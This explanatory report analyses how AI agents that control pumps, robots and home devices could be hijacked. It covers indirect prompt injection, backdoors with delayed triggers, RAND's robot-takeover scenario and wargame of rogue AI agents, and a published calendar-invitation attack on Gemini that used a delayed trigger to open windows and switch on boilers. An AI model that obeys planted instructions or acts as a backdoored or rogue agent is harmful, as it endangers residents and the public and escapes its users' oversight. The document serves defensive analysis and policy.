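# Hijacked AI agents that control machinery, and attacks on critical infrastructure

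## What such an attack requires

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Many agents work only on files, messages and web pages, but others operate household devices, robots, vehicles, and the control systems of factories, waterworks and power grids. An attacker could hijack a working agent of this second kind, so that it or the machine it runs follows the attacker's instructions. They could also corrupt the agent by altering its model, memory or software so that it misbehaves without further instructions. If many sites depend on the same agent, one compromise might affect all of them with no person directing the attack. No complete attack of this kind appears to be on the public record, although parts of one are.

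In a hypothetical example, a company sells a pumping service to ten small water utilities. Its agent reads tank levels, electricity prices, weather forecasts and maintenance emails, decides every hour which pumps to run and how fast, and sends the settings to each utility's control equipment. The company updates the agent from a single server. One evening an outsider sends the maintenance inbox a message that looks like a supplier's notice but contains instructions for the agent. Overnight the agent sends settings that drain the tanks in some towns and strain the pipes in others.

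Four things have to be true before the towns lose their water:

1. Entry: the attacker's text, data or code reaches the agent.
2. Authority over machinery: the agent may command equipment, either directly or through software that passes its commands on.
3. A shared component: the sites have something in common, such as a model, a vendor's service, firmware or a password, so that the same compromise works at many of them.
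4. A physical effect that survives local protections: relief valves, limits in the pump controllers and watchful staff all fail to stop the damage.

The attack requires all four conditions at once. If the agent never reads outside mail, the malicious message has no effect. If the agent only recommends settings, someone at each utility still has to enter the bad ones. If every utility runs a different system, the attack reaches only one town. If a float switch stops the pump in time, the attack causes only an alarm and a maintenance call. A demonstration that an agent obeys a planted email therefore shows that the first condition can be met, but leaves the other three untested.

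### Why the odds do not simply multiply

The four conditions can depend on each other, so the chance of each later one has to be estimated given that the earlier ones already hold. An attacker who takes over the pumping company's server, for example, gets entry, authority and the shared component in one step. Even for a single site, multiplying four estimates that treat the conditions as independent can wrongly make the chance of an attack seem too small to worry about.

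The error becomes enormous with many sites. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of compromising the pumping service, and that each utility then has a 50% chance of physical harm because its protections fail. Any one utility faces a yearly risk of 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. What is the chance that all ten suffer harm in the same attack?

The ten utilities share the service, so the 1% belongs in the calculation only once. If their protections fail independently of one another, the chance of an attack succeeding at all ten is 0.01 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. If the protections are alike, for example because one contractor set the same limits everywhere, they fail or hold together, and the chance is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. Treating the utilities as ten separate risks would give (1/200)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²³, which is far too low.

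The average number of damaged utilities per year is 0.05 in all three calculations. An insurer studying one town at a time would see no difference between them, but sharing a component concentrates the damage in rare years when all the utilities fail at once.

Physical differences between sites help the defender somewhat. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots, vehicles and other physical bodies, argues that the same action can have drastically different consequences depending on the physical state. A pump setting that bursts an old main in one town may be harmless in the next, so an attacker who sends one command everywhere should expect uneven results. But these differences also make it hard to approve a command once and treat it as safe from then on. And an agent whose job is to adjust settings for each town could,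 in principle, do the same for the attacker.

### How an attacker gets in

The most researched route is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a document or a road sign, and the agent follows them. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, without strict isolation between the two. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the model. With robots, the planted content can be a changed object or surface in the robot's surroundings. Ma and colleagues point out that such a change bypasses digital defences entirely and can keep working after a software update.

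An attacker can also corrupt an agent's model or memory in advance. Someone who can tamper with the training data may implant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger occurs. The model performs normally in tests that lack the trigger. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and a false entry in those notes can influence decisions long after the attacker has gone.

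An attacker can also take over the account the agent uses to log in, a software package it depends on, or the service that delivers its updates, all without tricking the model. This is ordinary hacking, and making the model harder to trick does not protect against it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot system into four layers: the physical parts, the operating software, the algorithms that perceive and decide, and, at the top, cloud services and data. The top layer includes remote updates and the data flows that connect a whole fleet (machines that run the same software or are controlled through the same remote service) to shared models. Taking over the update service therefore suits an attacker who wants to reach many sites, because it provides both a way in and a component that the whole fleet shares.

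*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 distinct published attacks on AI agents, drawn from 98 sources, into eight classes. It covers AI agents in general, with no special focus on those that run machinery. Prompt injection appears in the most papers, but the largest share of attacks targets the tools and connectors that link an agent to other software. These counts cover only what researchers and security teams have written up, so they are a poor guide to what attackers prefer.

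Their six-stage description of an attack is more useful here. The attacker inserts malicious content, the agent encounters it, the agent interprets it as an instruction or as evidence, the content triggers an action, the compromise persists or spreads, and the defenders detect it and recover. A long time can pass between insertion and activation. In the pump example, an attacker could place a backdoor in a routine update in March and set it to activate on a date in August. No one would need to be operating the attack when the ten utilities failed, and a trial run in April would have shown nothing wrong.

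Defences have had less testing than attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but in only 278 of them had anyone assessed the safeguard directly against that attack. Strong protection was uncommon. Filters that screen an agent's language are also less reliable around machinery, because an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous movement. For example, whether "Run pump two at full speed" is safe can depend on a valve downstream.

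### Three situations that are easy to confuse

A headline about an "AI attack on a water plant" could describe very different events. Criminals might use their own AI system to find a way into the plant's network and write the tools they need, even if the plant has no AI of its own. They might instead hijack an agent that the plant uses. Or there might be no attack, and the plant's own agent, told to cut the electricity bill, might let a tank run so low that the fire hydrants lose pressure.

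The four conditions describe attacks that hijack an agent. When attackers use AI only as a tool, they command the equipment themselves once they are inside, so the authority of the plant's own agents does not matter, and the main defences are the usual network and password protections. When an agent does harm that nobody asked for, there is no intruder to keep out, so the remaining defences are limits on what the agent may command and local protections that work regardless of who or what gave the order.

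Engineers have traditionally drawn a related distinction between safety, which deals with random faults and unintended interactions, and security, which deals with deliberate acts. Feng and colleagues think this distinction is blurring for machines that act on what they sense. Their example is lidar, the laser sensor many robots and cars use to measure distance. An attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same misreading and the same collision. The difference surely doesn't matter to the person standing in front of the machine, but investigators still need to know the cause to decide what to fix. The situations can also combine, as when an attacker uses one AI system to hijack another.

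### The equipment between an agent and a pump

Whether an agent has authority over machinery depends on the systems that connect them. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology. Most OT systems have programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at the lowest level. These are small industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves, motors or breakers. Operators monitor and control the plant from a control room through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software.

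Some plants add a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and logic. It brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit, whatever the main controls are commanding. A small waterworks may have only a relief valve and a float switch. Whether the fourth condition is met depends largely on these devices, and they protect best when an attacker cannot reach them over the network that carries the agent's commands.

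The Purdue model, a widely used map of industrial networks, arranges all this in levels from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies the model to show where industry uses AI. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued this guidance in December 2025.

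| Purdue level | What sits there | In the pump example | AI uses listed by CISA and its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | The pump and its pressure gauge | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | The PLC that starts and stops the pump | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including SCADA | The operator's screen for the pumping station | Early warning of equipment trouble |
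| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | The archive of flows and pressures | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and company networks | Email, billing, the link to the pumping company | Language models and agents for business workflows, analysis of plant data |

The agencies place predictive models, which forecast a number or flag an anomaly, mostly at levels 0 to 3. They place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. If language models were used only at those levels, an attacker who hijacked a language-model agent would gain access to the office network and would still have to cross several boundaries to reach a pump.

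But what a system can control depends on its connections rather than its level. The agent in the pump example runs on a vendor's server, far above the plant floor, and its settings still reach level 1. The table also mixes established uses with potential ones and does not count plants, so it cannot show how common the exceptions are. The agencies themselves expect equipment makers to sell more devices with built-in AI for modifying control, and they note that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work.

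### What AI commands in 2026

The claim that "AI runs the plant" is ambiguous because "AI" can refer to many kinds of software. CISA and its partners count even ladder logic, the simple rule diagrams engineers have long used to program PLCs, as a form of AI that does not learn. In the documented cases, *learned* systems at plants and utilities either control equipment or advise the people who control it.

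A gas plant at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia belongs in the first group. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents there directly control acid gas removal, which uses a chemical called amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and then extended their control in three phases until they ran the core process. The company reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, around 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. These are the supplier's own early figures, and it published them before a detailed evaluation was complete.

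So the second condition holds at Fadhili, but the others look harder to meet. Control agents of this type act on process measurements and do not take instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker would have to falsify sensor readings, corrupt the model or take over the control system. The agents were also trained on a simulator of one plant, which makes them less of a shared component than a language model that a thousand customers rent, though they run on a standard Yokogawa control platform. The engineers left the plant's local protections, its safety and interlock functions, fully intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. (An interlock is a rule, in wiring or software, that blocks a dangerous combination of actions.) That is a good reason to expect the protections to hold against an agent's mistakes, but weaker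 evidence that they would hold against an attacker who has got into the control system itself.

Language-model agents at utilities mostly advise. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes agents that his company, the software supplier OATI, built with the California grid operator and that are now used daily. Owners of power stations and lines must ask before taking equipment out of service, and the operator's western region receives more than 500 such requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission. Each night the agents analyse over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. In July 2026, the US automation company Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants that diagnose stalled start-ups, rank alarms and predict breakdowns, and act only with human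 approval. Emerson planned to launch them that autumn and has 28 more in preparation.

Human approval gives some protection, because a hijacked AI adviser has to get its bad advice past a person who knows the plant. But the selling point of AI advisers is that they do in minutes what took staff hours, and a reviewer who repeated the full analysis would lose that benefit. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. An adviser whose recommendations people nearly always accept has a good deal of influence over the plant in practice, even if it has no formal authority.

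Whether an agent can control machinery or only give advice depends on how the customer sets up the software that connects them, so a vendor's product description does not settle the question. *MCP Module Early Access* announces a trial module that links Inductive Automation's industrial software, Ignition, to language models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. Each customer writes the scripts that the model may call, so one plant might let it read a tank level while another lets it change the level. In the company's survey of early users, about 80% wanted agents to help build projects, which includes writing scripts and designing operator screens. An agent that does only this never commands a pump, but the code it writes may later do so, and an attacker who hijacked the agent could plant malicious code to run later.

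The invented example is set at a water utility, and real utilities are moving in that direction. The Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which runs 14 wastewater treatment plants, has piloted generative AI to optimise power use and chemical dosing, according to its supplier Xylem, and has worked with other utilities on a common agentic system. "Optimise" can mean anything from suggesting a dose to setting one, so the pilot doesn't prove that the AI had direct control. Amazon Web Services has published a design for a water-management agent whose permitted operations can include valve control. This closely matches the second condition, though only as a design. In Informed Infrastructure's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations*, David Torres, a product manager at Xylem's software line, argues more cautiously that some decisions should stay with people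 and that designers should settle which ones from the start. Electricity grids are at a comparable stage, with research money going to prototypes such as the "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", which POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists among the US Energy Department's awards of July 2026.

Robots and self-driving vehicles don't fit the Purdue levels well, because a single machine contains the sensors, the controller and the planner, and often has its own link to the cloud. Feng and colleagues describe a layered arrangement in which learned models choose the movements and the motors carry them out. An autonomous robot of this kind has authority over at least its own body from the day it leaves the factory, and remote updates can give all robots of the same model a shared component. An attacker would still need a way in, and a robot that can do serious damage before a person, an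 obstacle or an empty battery stops it.

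## The RAND scenario of civilian robots turned against infrastructure

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) wrote *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* at RAND, a US policy research organisation, to warn policymakers about what could happen if someone took over large numbers of autonomous robots at once. Their central claim is that a single software update may one day be enough to make millions of civilian robots act for an adversary.

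The RAND paper uses "robot" broadly, to include driverless cars, drones, and household and business machines. It projects a worldwide total for this decade that is far larger than the US federal workforce, including soldiers, and infers that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who are supposed to oversee them. This compares the whole world's robots with one country's officials, so a fairer count would narrow the gap. These numbers also matter less than whether one order can stop or repair a whole fleet.

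Vermeer and colleagues argue that an intruder could in principle take over robots because they depend on software and networks. Many robots may have the same flaw, so an attacker who finds it could take over all of them. Directing so many machines by hand would require many operators, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, would remove that limit. It could help the attacker find the flaws and then carry out the attacker's instructions in each machine without supervision. Vermeer and colleagues call a compromised robot an insider threat because it already works inside the home or facility it would attack. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive.

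Their main example is an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked machines attack the fuel stores around the harbour, while others block the roads and railways. The authors predict three effects:

- Blast, fire and hazardous chemicals endanger the million people who live or work in the area.
- The country loses a significant part of its capacity to refine and distribute petroleum, and the attack disrupts a third of its container shipping capacity.
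- People stop trusting robots and AGI until investigators have found the failures that allowed the attack. If robots have taken over much of the repair work by then, there may be too few trained people to do it.

A much smaller attack could cause the same shortage of repair crews. A water utility that had replaced its maintenance staff with robots would face it after losing only its own machines.

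Vermeer and colleagues don't expect every attacker to manage something on this scale. They match three kinds of attacker to four levels of harm:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of humans, AI and robots | General warfare with humans, AI and robots |
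| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Lone or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

A hijacked robot appeals to individuals because it lets them commit a crime with less risk of being injured or identified. The text also names a misaligned AGI, one pursuing goals its makers never intended, as a possible attacker, but the table does not list it.

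### What the scenario assumes

The paper's argument is strongest for one of the four conditions, authority over machinery. The abilities that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to a hijacker, so the possible harm grows with what the robot can do.

The RAND scenario's account of how attackers get into the robots rests mostly on the general point that attackers can hack anything with software and a network link. This point is reasonable, and researchers have demonstrated takeovers of real robots, including models from the Chinese maker Unitree that can infect one another.

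Vermeer and colleagues' assumption that many robots share a component with an exploitable flaw is harder to accept. The attack on the ports needs road vehicles, drones, locomotives and other robots at the same time. These would normally come from different makers and run different software, so one malicious update would not reach them all. AGI matters most to the argument here, because an AI that could break into many different systems in parallel wouldn't need them to share a flaw.

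The paper assumes the fourth condition. The ports example leaves out fire protection at the fuel stores, guards, and staff who might stop a vehicle by hand. It also depends on explosives, and the paper does not explain how the attackers would obtain them unnoticed.

Vermeer and colleagues also mention a milder scenario, in which driverless cars are disabled to cause traffic jams. A corrupted update to one manufacturer's cars could do that without any AGI. Local protections would not help much, because a car usually responds to a fault by stopping, which is what the attacker wants.

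The worst cases also assume large numbers of mobile robots with dexterous hands, but most robots today are of other kinds. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and these are typically arms fixed in place. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots that year, mainly for household tasks, but only about 7,000 full-size humanoids, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. The federation took these sales figures from a sample of suppliers and did not scale them up to the whole industry. Many of the humanoids did no productive work, because research institutions bought them or companies used them to generate training data, the federation's secretary general said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw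 billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

Sales are growing quickly from this small base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). That count includes robots for entertainment and research, which the federation's figure leaves out, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in all of 2026, while Bank of America expects 90,000 this year and 1.2 million by 2030. The International Federation of Robotics said in May 2026 that it did not expect mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

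The market's concentration supports RAND's concern better than its size does. Vermeer and colleagues worry that dependence on Chinese suppliers would give China opportunities to spy and commit sabotage through robots in the United States. According to Counterpoint, the five largest humanoid makers are all Chinese and account for 86% of shipments. Two of them, Agibot and Unitree, account for about three quarters. Even if neither company acted against a customer, an outsider who broke into either company's update service might reach a large part of the world's humanoids.

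Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. Their scenario shows that such an attack is conceivable, which is a reason to investigate it, but a government would need to know much more about the third and fourth conditions to decide how much to spend on prevention.

### The risk management pyramid

RAND's proposed defences form a pyramid with three layers. The base layer is designing robots to be safe from the start. Their software has to be reliable and tolerate physical damage and programming errors. A robot that can no longer do its job should go somewhere harmless, such as the corner of a room or the side of a road. People should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation.

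The middle layer is security, and the authors want regulators to require specified levels of it. Physical security should stop people from disabling a robot's safety features, attaching dangerous equipment or reaching its controls. Cybersecurity should keep out hackers, including those who use new methods that AGI makes possible.

Law is at the top and includes liability for manufacturers and vendors, safety and security standards, rules on where and how people may use robots, and bans on the most dangerous operations or combinations of features.

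Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and they think existing good practice for software-run machines could mitigate those risks if people applied it properly. Their alarming claims apply mainly to robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI. They suggest banning these robots in some sensitive settings or regulating them closely, and they would ban weaponised, general-purpose robots with AGI from all civilian use.

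For other robots, they apply the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity. A machine should have only the features its job requires, and regulators should ask for a justification before anyone adds more. They therefore prefer specialised robots to general ones, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Limits on speed, range of motion and grip strength follow the same reasoning, but these protect against hijacking only if the hardware enforces them, because an attacker who controls the software can remove limits set in software.

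The permitted features would depend on the setting. Cleaning robots would be acceptable in ordinary homes and offices but not in a military command centre. Among the authors' sample policies are:

- using narrow AI, built for navigation and set tasks, in place of AGI in robot controllers;
- requiring human authorisation and supervision before AGI writes or downloads a controller;
- blocking wireless signals except from authorised sources;
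- installing updates only while a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station;
- fitting receivers that respond to warning signals around sites such as refineries.

The charging-station rule would make it harder for an outsider to send a false update to a robot while it is working. It would do less against someone who had compromised the manufacturer, because each robot would download the malicious update the next time it charged. Restricting onboard computing works only in combination with the limits on wireless signals, because a robot that gets its plans from the cloud needs little computing power of its own. The wireless limits would rule out many current designs.

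Vermeer and colleagues concede that few, if any, restrictions on combinations of capabilities could be imposed without jeopardising economic competitiveness, because customers pay for the same abilities that cause concern. Enforcement would also be difficult, because malicious manufacturers could ignore a ban, legitimate ones could satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with the number of machines. The researchers still want governments to start now, since designs and standards are cheaper to change before robots are widespread. But a ban on AGI in robot controllers would need a legal definition of AGI, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues acknowledge in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that experts have not agreed on one.

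### Four rehearsals of the crisis

Smith and colleagues, also at RAND, ran an exercise to see what officials would want if prevention failed. They held four two-hour sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One session included only current and former officials.

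In the first turn, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

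In the first turn, participants kept returning to the question of who the attacker was, because each answer called for a different response. An attack by China would be an act of war, and participants wanted an assertive response to keep China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. Mobilising against China would make that cooperation very difficult, so if the government wrongly blamed China in the first days, it could lose the partner it needed most.

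Identifying the attacker would be even harder if someone had planted a backdoor months earlier, because investigators might find no live connection to trace. They would also have to work out whether the harm was an accident or an attack, and participants asked for a way to tell the two apart.

Participants listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible: stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolation of data centres that might be compromised, backup systems for essential services, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

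Later exercises in Europe suggest that officials can hesitate even when they know who is attacking. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, gave senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France a scenario in which criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Participants had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. Without a baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to such attacks, they also could not decide what to protect first.

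Smith and colleagues built the RAND scenario around loss of control, and in the script the agents had already spread across the world. The exercise was not designed to test whether such an attack could happen. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but that judgement depends on the spread they were told to assume.

The participants' doubts about shutting machines down apply to less extreme attacks as well. Participants in all four sessions wanted to switch off systems that might be infected, but they rated the government's ability to do so as poor. The government would need to know which machines were in use and which were vulnerable, and then coordinate with the companies that made and ran them, many of which were abroad. Some participants suggested building shutdown switches into the machines, while others raised concerns about security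 and civil rights. A remote switch that could stop a million robots would be a shared component, and an attacker who gained control of it could stop them all. Some participants therefore thought the switches would have to be physical, so that they might still work after an attacker had taken over the software.

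## A home assistant hijacked by a calendar invitation, and what many homes could do to a grid

The RAND scenario assumes that attackers can get into the machines they want to use. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) show a way into household machines that needs no stolen password and no flaw in the machines themselves. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, they attacked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, with calendar invitations whose titles contained instructions for it. When the calendar's owner asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the attacker's title along with the others. It later opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights in the owner's flat. The researchers used only their own accounts and premises, but they tested the version of Gemini that was publicly available in early 2025.

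### From the calendar to the boiler

In Gemini, a language model called the orchestrator handles the conversation with the user, plans the work and assigns tasks to separate agents for email, the calendar, home devices and phone apps. Two rules should have stopped a calendar entry from controlling the boiler. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, so the calendar agent cannot call the home agent. Each agent also keeps its working material private and returns only its output. But the calendar agent's output includes event titles, so when the user asked for the week's events, the attacker's text entered the conversation the orchestrator was working from.

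The text told Gemini to wait until the user made some ordinary reply, such as thanking it, and only then to operate the device. The delay got round the first rule. While the calendar agent was fetching events, it had no power to start the home agent. At the user's next reply, the orchestrator made the call itself, as the rules allow. The delay also hides the cause, because someone who says thank you and sees a window open has no reason to suspect a meeting title. TechRadar's *Not so smart anymore* likewise reports that the delay obscured where the actions came from. (It also says that shutters moved, where the paper describes windows.)

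An attacker needed the victim's email address, an ordinary laptop and less than a day of preparation. The attack also depended on the victim's settings, because Google Calendar can show invitations from everyone or only from known senders. Nassi and colleagues think most people never change the default. Limiting invitations to known senders would not stop a colleague or a former friend.

The researchers' experiment shows that the attack could work on the models of early 2025. They filmed their attacks but give no success rate over repeated attempts, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked.

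### The 14 scenarios and their risk ratings

Three of the 14 scenarios involve household devices. The researchers sorted the scenarios into five classes and rated each risk twice, first for Gemini as they found it and then assuming Google had adopted a set of safeguards they recommended.

| Class | What happens | Scenarios (first rating, rating with safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The planted text affects one conversation | Offensive speech (high, low); spam (medium, very low); phishing (very high, medium) |
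| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters the assistant's saved notes and affects later conversations | Disinformation (low, very low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium, very low) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Text that one agent read sets off a different agent | Opening windows (critical, medium); switching on the boiler (high, low); switching lights (high, low) |
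| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium, very low); locating the user (high, low); streaming video of the user (critical, medium); leaking meeting titles (very high, medium); leaking emails (critical, medium); a worm that emails itself to the victim's contacts (critical, medium) |

The ratings combine impact with likelihood, using a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the worst of four scores, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Five cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, and the sixth covers how much the victim has to do.

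The researchers scored the window attack's impact as severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident. Its six likelihood scores (3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2) average 2.5, which is above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Combined with the impact, this makes the risk critical. They gave the boiler attack the same likelihood but only a moderate impact.

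"Very likely" here means easy to carry out, regardless of how many people will try. The method also covers only harm to one private user, so the boiler's rating excludes the combined effect of a million boilers.

The paper says 73% of its 14 scenarios rate high or worse, but the correct figure is 71% (ten of 14). It also claims 14 demonstrations, but it presents phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks it did show, and relies on someone else's earlier demonstration for disinformation. These discrepancies don't affect the three household cases.

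### Google's fixes

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes. According to its statement in the paper, Google began requiring explicit user approval for risky operations, including device control. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier, a program that tries to recognise malicious instructions in the content Gemini reads. Google says the defences held when it reran the original attacks with many variations, but it was testing its own fixes. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its product.

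The researchers' proposed safeguards overlap with Google's. They suggest running a request twice, with and without the outside content, and asking the user for approval if the resulting actions differ. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, and a button to reverse an action afterwards.

The researchers estimated their lower ratings for an assistant with several of these safeguards but did not test one. They assume that an attacker would then need many computer chips, expertise in AI, months of preparation and detailed knowledge of the defences. This lowers the average likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If just one of the six factors were a step easier for an attacker than the researchers assume, the risk for the windows would return to high.

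There is a more basic reason for caution about classifiers. Schneier (2025) argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that nobody can block prompt injection in general while models mix commands with data. A company can test against every known attack and still be vulnerable to a new one.

User approval is probably the most useful of Google's changes for devices that move or heat up, because it can stop an attack even when the malicious text goes undetected. Someone who says thank you and is then asked whether to open the windows has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. Approval also makes a mass attack much harder, because an attacker who wanted to control a million boilers would need a million people to agree. The protection would weaken if assistants asked so often that people approved everything out of habit.

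### What one more boiler does to a grid

An attacker can send the same invitation to more people with almost no extra effort, as Nassi and colleagues point out. They also expect attacks that don't require a list of victims. For example, an attacker could put instructions in the name of a fake restaurant listing on an online map, where any assistant that looked up nearby restaurants might read them. Some assistants already summarise incoming messages automatically, so an attack on them might work without the user asking anything.

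One boiler makes no difference to a power grid, but a very large number switching on together could disturb the balance between supply and demand. Most power stations generate electricity with heavy rotors that turn in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current. This is 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the rotors' motion. They slow down and the frequency falls. The initial rate of change is

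df/dt = f0 · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

where

- df/dt is the rate at which the frequency changes, in Hz per second;
- f0 is the normal frequency;
- ΔP is supply minus demand, so it is negative when demand jumps;
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the generators' full rated power;
- S is the total rated power of the connected generators.

H times S is therefore the energy stored in the rotors. The 2 appears because this energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so losing 1% of the energy slows the rotors by about half a percent.

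Suppose 3 gigawatts (GW) of extra load appears at once on a 300 GW system with H = 4 seconds and f0 = 50 Hz. The rotors store 4 × 300 = 1,200 gigawatt-seconds, and the extra load drains 3 gigawatt-seconds, or 0.25%, every second. The frequency falls by half that percentage, or about 0.06 Hz per second. If each home adds 2 kilowatts (kW), it takes 1.5 million homes to add 3 GW.

A real event suggests the example is about right. When a link exporting 1,000 megawatts (MW) from France to Great Britain failed, continental Europe suddenly had too much power. *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage*, from the European transmission operators' association ENTSO-E, reports that frequency rose by 0.010 to 0.017 Hz per second. A disturbance of that size would have changed the example system's frequency by 0.021 Hz per second, so the real grid had somewhat more inertia. Its frequency settled only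 0.043 Hz above where it started, because automatic controls responded.

Without any such response, the frequency in the 3 GW example would take about 40 seconds to fall from 50 to 47.5 Hz if it kept falling at its initial rate. A blackout in Europe is hard to avoid below that level, according to guidelines that Soltan, Mittal and Poor cite in a study discussed later. So avoiding a blackout depends on how much power the controls can add in the first few seconds.

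### The reserve in continental Europe

Grid operators keep generating capacity ready to respond automatically when the frequency changes. Continental Europe's operators have historically sized this reserve for a "reference incident" of 3,000 MW in either direction, the worst combination of failures they expect, according to a text of theirs published by Luxembourg's regulator, ILR (2025). They amended the sizing rule on 18 December 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves* (2025), so the present requirement may differ.

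The 1.5 million homes in the example would therefore use up all of the historical reserve but not exceed it. In a 2016 study, ENTSO-E did not consider lower inertia critical for a 3,000 MW incident as long as the continental grid stayed connected. It was more worried about the grid splitting into parts, as happened on 4 November 2006, because each part then has less inertia to resist the disturbance.

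The reserve also has to cover other frequency deviations and the loss of large power stations, so less of it would be available if an attack coincided with one of these. Continental Europe's frequency was outside its standard range for 13,922 minutes in 2025, which is under 3% of the year and within the limit of 15,000 minutes, according to ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Smaller grids are easier to disturb. On a system a tenth the size of the example, with the same H, 150,000 homes would cause the same initial fall in frequency. In its *Pan-European System Needs Report* (2020), ENTSO-E expects inertia to decline in all of Europe's grids as renewable generation grows, with the largest effects in small ones.

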